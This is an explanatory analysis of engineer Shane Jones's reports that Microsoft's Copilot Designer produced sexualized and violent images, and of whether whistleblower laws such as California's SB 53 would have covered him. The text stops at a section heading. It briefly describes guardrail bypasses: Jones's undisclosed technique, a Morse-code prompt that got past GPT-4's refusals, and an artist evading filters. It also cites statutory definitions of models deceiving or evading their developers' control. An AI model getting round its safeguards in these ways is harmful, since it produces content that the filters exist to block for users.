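# Shane Jones, Copilot Designer and the legal protection of AI whistleblowers

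## What Shane Jones reported, and to whom

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft when he warned that Copilot Designer, a Microsoft AI image generator, produced violent and sexualized pictures. Between December 2023 and March 2024, he took the warning to his managers, OpenAI, members of Congress, the attorney general of Washington State, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer protection agency) and a committee of Microsoft's board. When the technology news site GeekWire asked him in January 2024, he said he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if he needed it.

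A whistleblower law forbids an employer to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing through the proper channels. The core case in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the law and AI research group LawAI, is an employee who sees the employer break the law and tells the authorities. Jones's case is different because he named no law that Microsoft had broken, and the harm he described was smaller than what lawmakers have mostly had in mind when writing rules for AI. SB 53, the AI safety statute that California adopted in September 2025, protects certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk", which means roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, objects in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* to how much that leaves out. He imagines an employee who reveals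 that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. Few people would call that harm trivial, but a report of it would probably fall short of California's threshold.

Jones's reports belong in the same middle ground. An image generator that sexualizes women unprompted, in a product that Microsoft advertised for everyone, can do real damage without killing anyone. There was also little law written for people like him. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, says that tech workers have no federal whistleblower statute of their own and have to rely on more general laws where those apply. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, existed in 2024.

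### The engineer and the product

Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Jones's job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers (*Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*). Jones addressed Washington State's members of Congress as "my representatives", so he presumably lived in the state, where Microsoft is based.

Press coverage does not make clear whether safety testing was part of Jones's job. CNN reported that he "works on" red teaming, which sounds like a job description. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or produce harmful output. In the letter CNN was summarizing, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), Jones wrote of "my personal research and red teaming efforts", and elsewhere he called the research "independent". That wording suggests that he tested the tool in his own time, though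 he did not say so outright. Microsoft's account supports this reading. The company told reporters that it had dedicated red teams and that Jones was not associated with any of them, according to Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024).

Copilot Designer generates pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Microsoft introduced it in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By the time of Jones's complaints, it ran on DALL-E 3, a model trained by OpenAI, Microsoft's close business partner. Microsoft added its own safeguards and offered the product under its own name.

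OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which set out the model's risks and the company's precautions, listed several layers of protection. OpenAI had filtered the most explicit material out of the training data. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others before they reached the image model. Classifiers checked both the prompts and the resulting images. Because some of these protections were in ChatGPT rather than in the model, another product built on the same model could behave differently. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" lay with DALL-E, but that people who made images through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results because ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems.

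### Two complaints, not one

Jones made two separate complaints about the images, which press reports often ran together. The Star's *Microsoft staffer warns regulators about harmful AI content* (2024) is typical. It opens with his letters about Copilot Designer's abusive and violent content, then moves directly to a security vulnerability in DALL-E, as if the vulnerability explained the content.

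Jones's earlier complaint was about a vulnerability he found at the start of December 2023, which he described as a way around some of the guardrails that keep DALL-E 3 from making harmful images. The complaint concerned deliberate misuse, since a user would have to set out to get a forbidden image. It was primarily about OpenAI's model and secondarily about Microsoft's product. Both companies later denied that his technique got past their safety systems.

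In late January 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had come from an online group that commonly used Microsoft Designer, another Microsoft tool built on DALL-E 3. Jones cited the episode as an example of the abuse he had worried about. He did not claim the group had used the technique he found.

Jones also complained that Copilot Designer produced objectionable pictures in response to ordinary requests. While looking into the vulnerability, he had come to believe that the model had "systemic" problems. His clearest example is the prompt "car accident". In an internal post that he later attached to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he wrote that those two words alone produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car, and several of women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking past.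 He also wrote that the prompt "pro choice" routinely led to images that were "insensitive or outright alarming", which he took as a tendency to demonize women's reproductive health and their right to make their own medical decisions.

Other prompts that Jones reported asked openly for disturbing images, and the filter should have refused them. He said the tool accepted a prompt for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles and would return "endless" images of children with photorealistic weapons. It also accepted "teenagers 420 party", which uses a slang term for cannabis, and produced pictures of underage drinking and drug use. Axios remarked that some of Jones's finds seemed less dangerous than others, and that many such images were easy to find on social media and in search results. Jones himself wrote that the product did "a pretty good job" of catching widespread gun violence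 and blood.

Jones collected more than 200 images that he found concerning and sent the board committee a link to the archive. The collection is good evidence that the product could make such pictures but weak evidence of how often it did, because Jones picked the examples and didn't say in his letters how many unobjectionable images he had generated along the way. He wrote that the prompt "car accident" randomly produced a sexualized woman in "some" of the pictures.

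Jones also had evidence from outside his own archive that the model sexualized women. OpenAI had described the tendency in its system card on October 3, 2023, two months before his first report. The company wrote that harmless prompts "could occasionally lead" an early version of DALL-E 3 to generate suggestive content, and that the problem was worst in images of women. One of its sample prompts described a person enjoying a picnic in the park. OpenAI also cited research linking exposure to such imagery with harm to the well-being of women and girls. Jones quoted this passage at length in his internal post and again in both of his March letters, as proof that the companies had known.

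The passage supports him only in part. It describes a version that OpenAI tested before release, and on the next page the company reported a fix. When a classifier detected a racy image, the system ran the prompt again and steered away from whatever had triggered the classifier. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the fault, the version that OpenAI launched produced such content 0.7% of the time. Jones left that figure out. He would presumably have answered that the fault persisted in the version Microsoft was using, which is what he told the board, and a rate that OpenAI measured for its own release does not settle how Copilot Designer behaved. The system card does show that OpenAI knew of the risk and had told the public about it. Jones objected that Microsoft had not passed the warning on to Copilot Designer's users.

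### Who heard what, and when

Over about three months, Jones took his concerns first to his managers and then to outside authorities. GeekWire reported the dates of his first two steps, and O'Brien reported the month of the Senate meeting. The other dates come from Jones's letters and posts.

| Date | Recipient | What Jones reported or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | His leadership team at Microsoft, then the company's internal security incident system | Reported the DALL-E 3 vulnerability |
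| December 9, 2023 | OpenAI, through its website | Submitted details of the same vulnerability |
| December 14, 2023 | OpenAI's board, in a public letter on LinkedIn | Suspend DALL-E 3 at once, in OpenAI's own products and in the service it sells to other developers; review how OpenAI built and released the model |
| January 30, 2024 | Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and Washington's attorney general, Bob Ferguson | Look into the risks of DALL-E 3 and similar tools and into the companies' governance; create a government channel for reporting AI risks |
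| February 2024 | Staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Met them to share his concerns, and gave them documents |
| February 14, 2024 | Microsoft employees, on an internal forum | Take Copilot Designer out of public use temporarily |
| March 6, 2024 | Lina Khan, chair of the FTC | Educate the public about the product's risks; work with companies on disclosure |
| March 6, 2024 | The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board | Open two independent investigations and one independent review |

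The table leaves out some contacts that Jones mentioned without dating them. He reported several problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and he met senior managers in charge of Copilot Designer.

Jones turned to OpenAI because staff handling Microsoft's incident system closed his case on the day he filed it and suggested that he try OpenAI's website. When OpenAI did not reply, he published a letter to its board. In it he said he feared for the mental health of children and of people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence or hate crimes. He also thought it a mistake to add content filters to a model after training, and wanted OpenAI to start by removing harmful material from the training data. OpenAI had already explained in the system card why this is not simple. It had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied more on narrow ones, partly because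 the broad filters removed a disproportionate number of images of women and so biased the model against depicting them.

Jones told Microsoft about the LinkedIn letter soon after posting it, and deleted it when his manager passed on a demand from the legal department. By January 30 he was writing to elected officials about the risks of the model and also about what he called Microsoft's efforts to silence him. He asked for a system in which employees of AI companies could raise concerns "without fear of retaliation by their employer".

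In an internal post on February 14, Jones shifted his focus again, from OpenAI's model to Microsoft's product. He published it in a forum called Senior Leader Connection, where by his count it drew more than 70,000 views. He repeated a line from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said of the Swift images that "we have to act".

### The letters of March 6

In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones asked the board committee for two independent investigations and an independent review. The first investigation would examine whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him take down his open letter. The second would examine management's decisions to keep marketing AI products with "significant public safety risks" without disclosing the known risks to consumers, including children. The review would cover how Microsoft handles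 reports of problems with its AI and whether its processes and training were adequate for a serious incident.

Jones supported the last request with specific complaints. The Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees. People who wrote to it received no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's handling of cybersecurity threats, which he considered first-rate. He also cited Google as a good example because it had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people within days of a public outcry.

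In his letter to the FTC, Jones asked the agency to help educate the public about the risks of Copilot Designer, especially parents and teachers who might recommend it for schoolwork. He also hoped the agency would work with companies to make AI safer and disclose its risks more prominently. He did not ask it to investigate Microsoft, fine it or order the product off the market. He posted this letter on LinkedIn too, CNN reported.

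Jones wrote that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for everyone, "including children of any age", while the company was "well aware" internally that it created harmful images. He had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he proposed that it instead add warnings to the product and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft did neither, he wrote, and went on advertising Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device.", which it had used in a Super Bowl commercial. These claims come close to accusing Microsoft of misleading its customers, but Jones did not say the marketing was unlawful or name any statute or regulation it might have broken.

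### Four questions for any whistleblower law

Whether a statute would cover reports like these depends on whom it protects, what kind of misconduct they report, who receives the report, and which forms of retaliation it forbids. Laws differ on all four points, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Some protect job applicants, interns and volunteers as well as current and former employees. Most require the report to concern a listed category of misconduct, and the lists vary. Some protect only reports to particular recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general, while others also protect public statements. Jones's recipients ranged from his own managers to LinkedIn users, so a single law could cover some of his reports and not others. Statutes typically forbid firing someone in retaliation for a protected report, but some cover a suspension only if it lasts long enough,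 and few address retaliation outside the employment relationship, such as a defamation suit.

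## How Microsoft, OpenAI and others responded

### The demand to delete the letter

Jones later wrote that he promptly told his leadership team about the LinkedIn letter because he had already shared his concerns with them and because Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board. According to the account he gave lawmakers in January, the manager who relayed the legal department's demand told him to take the letter down immediately and said the lawyers would email their justification very soon. Jones took the letter down but never received the email.

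Jones repeatedly asked for an explanation over the following month. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, written almost three months after the deletion, he said that the legal department still refused to communicate with him directly. He did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on to OpenAI's board or had only wanted to keep it out of the news.

This account comes entirely from Jones, and in the statements that reporters quoted, Microsoft neither disputed it nor explained the demand. The lawyers may have had an ordinary reason, since Jones had announced an unfixed security flaw in a partner's product, and companies generally want such flaws kept quiet until they are fixed. But he had not described how to exploit the flaw, and he had stated at the top of the letter that the opinions were his own. Microsoft's silence afterwards is harder to explain than the demand,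 because a short email would have settled the matter.

### The argument over internal channels

Microsoft's first public response was that Jones had gone outside the company too early. In a statement to GeekWire on January 30, 2024, it said it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that he use them to have his concerns tested "before escalating it publicly".

Jones replied that evening that he had used Microsoft's internal reporting channels. On December 1 his leadership team had told him to file the vulnerability in Report It Now, the company's security incident system. The reply that closed his case said that the people handling the system monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that his report did not seem to affect either. Microsoft had also said in its statement that it was "connecting with this colleague" about his remaining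 concerns, but Jones wrote that nobody had contacted him as of five o'clock that afternoon.

Microsoft then added to its statement that it had encouraged Jones to use OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had also passed his feedback to OpenAI. The addition helps Microsoft by suggesting that someone there took the report seriously enough to forward it, but it also concedes much of what Jones had said. Microsoft could hardly fault him for neglecting its internal channels after referring him to OpenAI.

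By March Microsoft had softened its tone. It told CNBC, the business news channel that first reported Jones's letters of March 6, that it appreciated employees' efforts "in studying and testing our latest technology", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI* carried the fullest version of Microsoft's position. The company said it had arranged meetings for Jones with product leaders and employees who worked on responsible AI. It said it had also encouraged him to create and share an anonymous user ID so that the product team could look at his prompts and try to reproduce the results, and that he had agreed to share it.

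Jones confirmed part of this when he told the board committee that he had met the senior managers in charge of Copilot Designer. By March, both sides agreed that Microsoft had heard his concerns. He complained that Microsoft kept selling the product without warnings and had no dependable way of handling reports like his.

Jones called Microsoft's internal processes "confusing, inconsistent, and immature". The company's security staff had a proper system for logging incidents, but they had turned his report away. The Office of Responsible AI accepted reports about harmful content through its five-person mailbox, but as far as he could tell, nobody monitored it around the clock. He wanted Microsoft to build a tool that would track a problem from first report to resolution.

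Microsoft also pointed to the feedback tools inside its products. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that Jones told CNBC the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day through product feedback, and that someone had told him the team lacked the resources to investigate them all. That figure is secondhand, and it does not show how many of the complaints were about harmful images. Microsoft called its channels robust but gave reporters no numbers that would let an outsider judge that claim.

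### What the denials covered

Microsoft and OpenAI both denied in January that Jones had found a working exploit. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI told GeekWire much the same and said it had looked into the report as soon as it received it.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the exploit, because none of the parties has published the technique. Both accounts may be true. Jones claimed to have got past "some of" the guardrails, and DALL-E 3 had several layers of them, so a prompt could get past one filter and still be blocked by another. But Jones also said the technique let him create disturbing, violent images, which suggests that the remaining layers did not stop them in his case.

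Neither denial addresses Jones's complaint that ordinary requests could produce harmful images. Someone who types "car accident" and gets a woman in her underwear has not bypassed any safeguards. OpenAI told GeekWire in general terms that its classifiers steered the model away from harmful images, but Jones's point was that the safeguards in Copilot Designer were not enough.

There is independent evidence for this second complaint. Engadget reported that CNBC used the standard version of the software to recreate "just about every scenario" Jones had described. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* described further tests, in which the tool readily drew Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking or taking drugs. It also returned copyrighted characters for neutral prompts such as "video game plumber". Those results support what Jones told the FTC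 about trademarks and copyright more than what he said about women. Like his own archive, the journalists' tests showed that the tool could produce such pictures but did not measure how often it did. In its quoted March statements, Microsoft did not deny that the images were real.

### What changed in the product

Microsoft tightened its image tools at least twice during these months, first in late January 2024, after explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread online. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that the company had added protections to Designer, and SiliconANGLE wrote that these included stronger filtering of text prompts. Microsoft did not accept that its tool was to blame. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reported that the company's investigation could not confirm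 that anyone made the Swift pictures with Designer, and Microsoft told GeekWire it was acting "out of extreme caution".

Microsoft made a second round of changes within two days of the March letters. By March 8 Copilot Designer blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", as well as requests for images of teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which drew on a second CNBC report. Users also saw a warning that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried the blocked phrases a few days later and got a message citing Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines.

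Microsoft's fixes were blunt, and seem to have blocked certain phrases regardless of what the user intended. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* describes a refused request for an image of "a pro choice person". The refusal message said that some words are blocked automatically and that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake".

Rewording a request could still produce the old results. CNBC could still get images of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and the prompt "automobile accident" produced women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. Windows Central found that the tool refused "automobile accident" on its own but accepted it in a polite question, and none of the resulting images showed women dressed that way. This does not contradict CNBC's result, since a handful of images from one user can easily miss an intermittent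 fault. CNBC's result matters more because it means that the tool still tended to sexualize women in response to a harmless prompt after the changes, which was the part of Jones's complaint that blocking phrases was least suited to fix.

Open MIC, a group that files shareholder proposals on technology companies, described a separate assessment of Designer by the ratings company NewsGuard. The app produced harmful content in 12% of NewsGuard's test scenarios, and in 3.6% after Microsoft adjusted the safety settings. Nothing links that test to Jones, and no comparable figures are public for the faults he reported.

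### Did Jones cause the changes?

The events of March 6 very likely led to the second round of changes, given the timing and the choice of prompts. Microsoft did not say so, but told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place", which would make the new blocks routine maintenance. However, Microsoft's routine maintenance had not blocked the "pro choice" and assault rifle prompts in the three weeks after Jones described both to thousands of colleagues on the internal forum.

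The letters and the press coverage came on the same day, so it is harder to tell which of them prompted the changes. The only prompt Jones quoted in his letter to the FTC was "car accident", and variations on it still worked on March 8. The 420 prompt appeared in CNBC's story but not in the text of his letters to the agency or the board. This slightly favors the story as the cause, although the archive of images he sent the board may have contained the same example. The January changes also followed press coverage, 404 Media's reporting on the Swift images, rather than Jones's reports in December. Windows Central observed that Microsoft often adjusts the tool's guardrails only after its images make headlines.

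If that is right, Jones got results mainly by talking to a journalist. But his earlier reports gave CNBC a documented story with specific prompts to try.

### Officials, experts and skeptics

The FTC confirmed it had received the letter. Its director of public affairs, Douglas Farrar, told Axios that the agency had no comment. The members of Congress Jones had written to did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg, whose report ran in The Star.

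There is no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board took up any of Jones's requests, according to *Shane Jones*, an undated case page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises people with concerns about AI companies. There is also no public sign that Congress or Washington's attorney general followed up on his letter, beyond the meeting with Senate staff in February. The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft later that year, but Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) described an antitrust case about businesses such as cloud computing and software licensing, with no apparent connection to Jones. The FTC usually keeps its inquiries confidential, so it may have acted on his letter without the public knowing.

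Several outside experts supported Jones in the press. Tinglong Dai, a professor at the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, told TechTarget that the concerns were valid and that Microsoft would inevitably have to spend heavily on moderating and testing its model. Stacey Lee, who teaches law and ethics at the same school, called whistleblowers "our early-warning system" in an interview with Axios. Davi Ottenheimer of the startup Inrupt blamed Microsoft's decision to eliminate its ethics and society team, which he thought had left employees with no internal mechanism for such problems. By Jones's own account, however, Microsoft still had an Office of Responsible AI, which he had used but did not think worked.

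The analyst Mark Beccue was more doubtful. He told TechTarget that many people had quickly reported the faults in Google's Gemini, whereas Microsoft's tool had been available for some time and "nobody else is saying anything about seeing this issue". His doubt was reasonable, since one man had chosen the examples, but he overstated it. OpenAI had described the sexualization of women in its own system card, and CNBC had reproduced Jones's results. The Decoder also recalled that an artist, Josh McDuffie, had shown in December how to make the tool draw the mutilated heads of well-known politicians, and said that Microsoft had ignored his reports for weeks. However, McDuffie deliberately bypassed the filters, so his case is weak evidence of what ordinary users saw.

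Beccue's comparison is also relevant to the contrast Jones drew between Microsoft and Google. Jones praised Google for suspending Gemini's images of people and told Microsoft's board that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had addressed the problem in a memo to employees. He wrote that Microsoft needed "to lead, not follow or fall behind". Google's example shows that a large company could withdraw a feature quickly when it wanted to. But Google acted under a public outcry over pictures that anyone could find on social media, such as people of color in Nazi-era uniforms. Jones wanted Microsoft to act on one employee's warning before any such outcry, and Google's conduct does not show that Google would have done that either.

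### What happened to Jones

Jones appears to have kept his job at Microsoft. AIWI lists him as still working there as a principal software engineering manager and says he still tests AI products in his spare time. There is no more recent public account of his employment. The Decoder had already called him a manager in March 2024, so the change from "lead" probably doesn't indicate a promotion. AIWI knows of no legal support he received.

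Jones's relations with OpenAI improved. The company met him to discuss his concerns, according to AIWI, and later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw. By writing a request in Morse code, users could get GPT-4 to produce DALL-E 3 images it would have refused to make if asked in English. Jones responded that OpenAI valued independent researchers' work and had taken his feedback on board.

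Microsoft is not reported to have dismissed, demoted or disciplined Jones. Its only known action against his speaking out was to demand that he delete the LinkedIn letter. Whistleblower laws mostly apply once an employer has punished someone, so his case can test them only in part. His reports can show which disclosures a statute would cover, but for most of them any punishment is hypothetical.

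## Would California's SB 53 have protected him?

SB 53 would almost certainly not have protected Jones, even if it had been in force in 2024. He appears to have worked outside California, his employer had not trained a model large enough for the law to apply, and his job probably did not qualify. He also reported a kind of harm that the law does not cover. Any one of these problems would have defeated a claim.

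California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety documents and report serious incidents. It also added sections to the Labor Code that protect some of those developers' employees from retaliation. Section 1102.5 of the code, the state's general whistleblower statute, still protects employees in any industry who report suspected violations of law.

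### Where he worked

California's Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts come under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Jones presumably lived and worked in Washington State, so SB 53 would not ordinarily have applied to him, whatever he reported.

Washington had whistleblower statutes for state and local government workers but no general one for private employees. Private employees could rely on a court-made rule that lets workers sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. In *Dicomes v. State* (1989), the Washington Supreme Court indicated that the rule can protect someone who reports conduct contrary to the letter or the policy of the law, if they are trying to serve the public good. Jones therefore might not have had to show an outright violation. But the rule covers dismissal, and in *White v. State* (1997) the same court refused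 to extend it to an employee whose employer had transferred her, so it would not have helped Jones resist a demand to delete a post.

### Whether Microsoft was a frontier developer

SB 53's whistleblower rules bind only a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Copilot Designer ran on a model that OpenAI had trained, and OpenAI's computing would not have counted toward Microsoft's total because the definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The two companies' partnership would not have changed this, since the act combines affiliates' revenue when identifying large frontier developers but does not combine their computing.

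In late January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Microsoft has since published details of its own large models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from June, describes MAI-Base-1, a model with 34.7 billion active parameters (those in use at any one time) trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so MAI-Base-1 would have taken about 7 × 10^24 operations before reinforcement learning, or 7% of the threshold.

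MAI-Base-2, the next model, comes much closer to the threshold. It has 80 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it for 38 days in August and September 2026 on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. At Nvidia's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, those processors could have performed about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time, but no training run sustains the rated speed. Microsoft reported 35% utilization for one part of the model. The same rate throughout would put the total near 5 × 10^25, about half the threshold. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly double that figure.

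The initial training of MAI-Base-2 therefore probably fell short of the threshold. But the law also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and computing the developer only intends to use, so Microsoft may already qualify in late 2026 or may soon.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company revised in February with SB 53 in mind, does not state that any Microsoft model has crossed the act's threshold. It encourages all employees to report concerns about AI governance, allows them to do so anonymously, and promises them protection from retaliation. As written, this policy is broader than SB 53 and would cover complaints like Jones's. But an employee could not enforce a company policy as easily as a statute.

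### Whether he was a covered employee

SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk extends only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The text of section 1107 on FindLaw lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, with resulting death, injury or property loss;
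- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI thinks a court could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because they guard the model weights. It thinks a court could also limit the term to safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

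Jones would have struggled to qualify under either reading. Microsoft said he belonged to none of its red teams, and he seems to have done his testing in his own time. "Responsible" suggests a duty that comes with the job rather than one an employee takes on voluntarily. The vulnerability he found in December 2023 let users bypass content filters but did not give them access to model weights. Even a full-time tester of sexual content might not qualify, since none of the four incidents involves offensive images.

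Other employees still have some protection. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that anyone at a frontier developer may report that the company is violating SB 53 itself. Only covered employees may report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law.

### What he reported

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's own work with a foundation model, whether building, storing, using or releasing it, must contribute materially to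 that harm. The harm also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

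The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The images Jones reported fall well outside this definition. The harms he described were mostly to people's mental health and dignity. Even if a court accepted psychological harm as "serious injury", which the statute does not define, the harm would have been spread over many users and many separate pictures. LawAI notes that even a model that could cause hundreds of deaths might fall outside the definition if those deaths would happen separately, at different times.

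The pictures do not fit any of the three pathways either. Jones's best argument would be that a model has evaded the control of both its user and its developer when it responds to the prompt "car accident" with a picture of a woman in her underwear. That stretches the meaning of "evading", and he would still have needed more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident.

Jones's complaint about marketing would not have qualified as a report that Microsoft was violating SB 53. The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their published safety frameworks. An advertisement implying that an image generator is suitable for everyone is not a statement about catastrophic risk or a safety framework.

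### Whom he told

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 has a similar list, but it includes any government or law enforcement agency, and the colleague who can investigate or correct the problem need not be a covered employee. The table shows which recipients of Jones's reports fit each list, without considering the laws' other requirements.

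| Recipient | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| His managers | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's board committee | Probably | Probably |
| Security incident staff and the Office of Responsible AI | Only covered employees with power to act | Anyone with power to act |
| FTC | Yes | Yes |
| Members of Congress and Senate committee staff | Unclear | Unclear |
| Washington's attorney general | Probably not | Probably |
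| OpenAI | No | No |
| Readers of Microsoft's internal forum | Only those who qualify above | Only those who qualify above |
| LinkedIn users | No | No |

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin, raises two of the uncertainties: whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" and whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The rest of the act suggests it means California's, because it orders the attorney general to publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, and a state legislature cannot give that order to a federal official. Washington State's attorney general would not fit either reading.

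SB 53 would not have protected the LinkedIn letter because the public is not on either list of recipients. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The FTC would have been a proper recipient for Jones's letter to it, but sending the letter there would not have protected him for also posting it on LinkedIn.

SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Microsoft's demand that Jones delete the December letter would probably not have broken this ban. A single instruction from a manager might count as enforcing a policy, though Microsoft never told Jones which policy it had in mind. More importantly, the instruction kept him from addressing OpenAI and the public, which the statute does not list as recipients of protected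 reports. The instruction did not stop him from going to the authorities, and he wrote to members of Congress about six weeks later. An order not to contact the FTC would have been a much clearer violation.

### The same report from a safety employee in California

SB 53 would not protect even a safety employee at a California frontier developer who found the same images in her company's own product, because the images pose no catastrophic risk. If her job covered the risk of critical safety incidents and she told her manager and the FTC what Jones reported in March 2024, she would meet the law's requirements for location, employer, employee and recipient of the report.

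An employee with a complaint like Jones's would not benefit from the internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires at large frontier developers, because the statute requires it only for catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. The channel must accept anonymous reports, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and put the reports before officers and directors every quarter. Jones wanted a similar process at Microsoft.

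Section 1102.5 might protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that her report disclosed a violation of a state or federal statute. The best candidate is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

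Under this test, the phrase "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." is weak evidence, because most people would take it as a promise about access to Copilot rather than about the pictures it makes. The app's "E for Everyone" rating is stronger evidence, because a parent who sees it could reasonably assume that an innocent request will not return sexualized images, and would probably care if it did. Jones also said that Microsoft knew of the problem and had refused to add a warning or change the rating.

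The main weakness is that Jones never measured how often the fault occurred, and a rating is not misleading merely because a filter fails on rare occasions. OpenAI had also described the tendency publicly, so it is harder to argue that anyone hid it, although few parents read system cards. The FTC might well have lost such a case, but an employee can have reasonable cause to suspect a violation without proving one.

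She would not have to name the law in her report either. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeals court held that section 1102.5 does not require an employee to state that a specific law is being broken. The employee must disclose the relevant information and reasonably believe that it shows unlawful activity. She would still have to identify a law if she went to court.

An employer could argue that Jones did not believe the marketing was illegal, because he never called it illegal and asked the FTC to educate the public and work with companies. Adding one sentence to the letter, such as "I believe this rating misleads parents", would have made that argument much weaker. The theory would also do little to protect his December report, in which he did not accuse anyone of misleading customers.

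If the company then punished her, section 1102.5 would give her much the same help in court as SB 53. Once she showed that the report had contributed to her punishment, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer, so a lawsuit for damages would be the greater threat. If the company fired her, she could also sue under California's court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this option avoids SB 53's nearly impossible burdens.

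### Why the scope is so narrow

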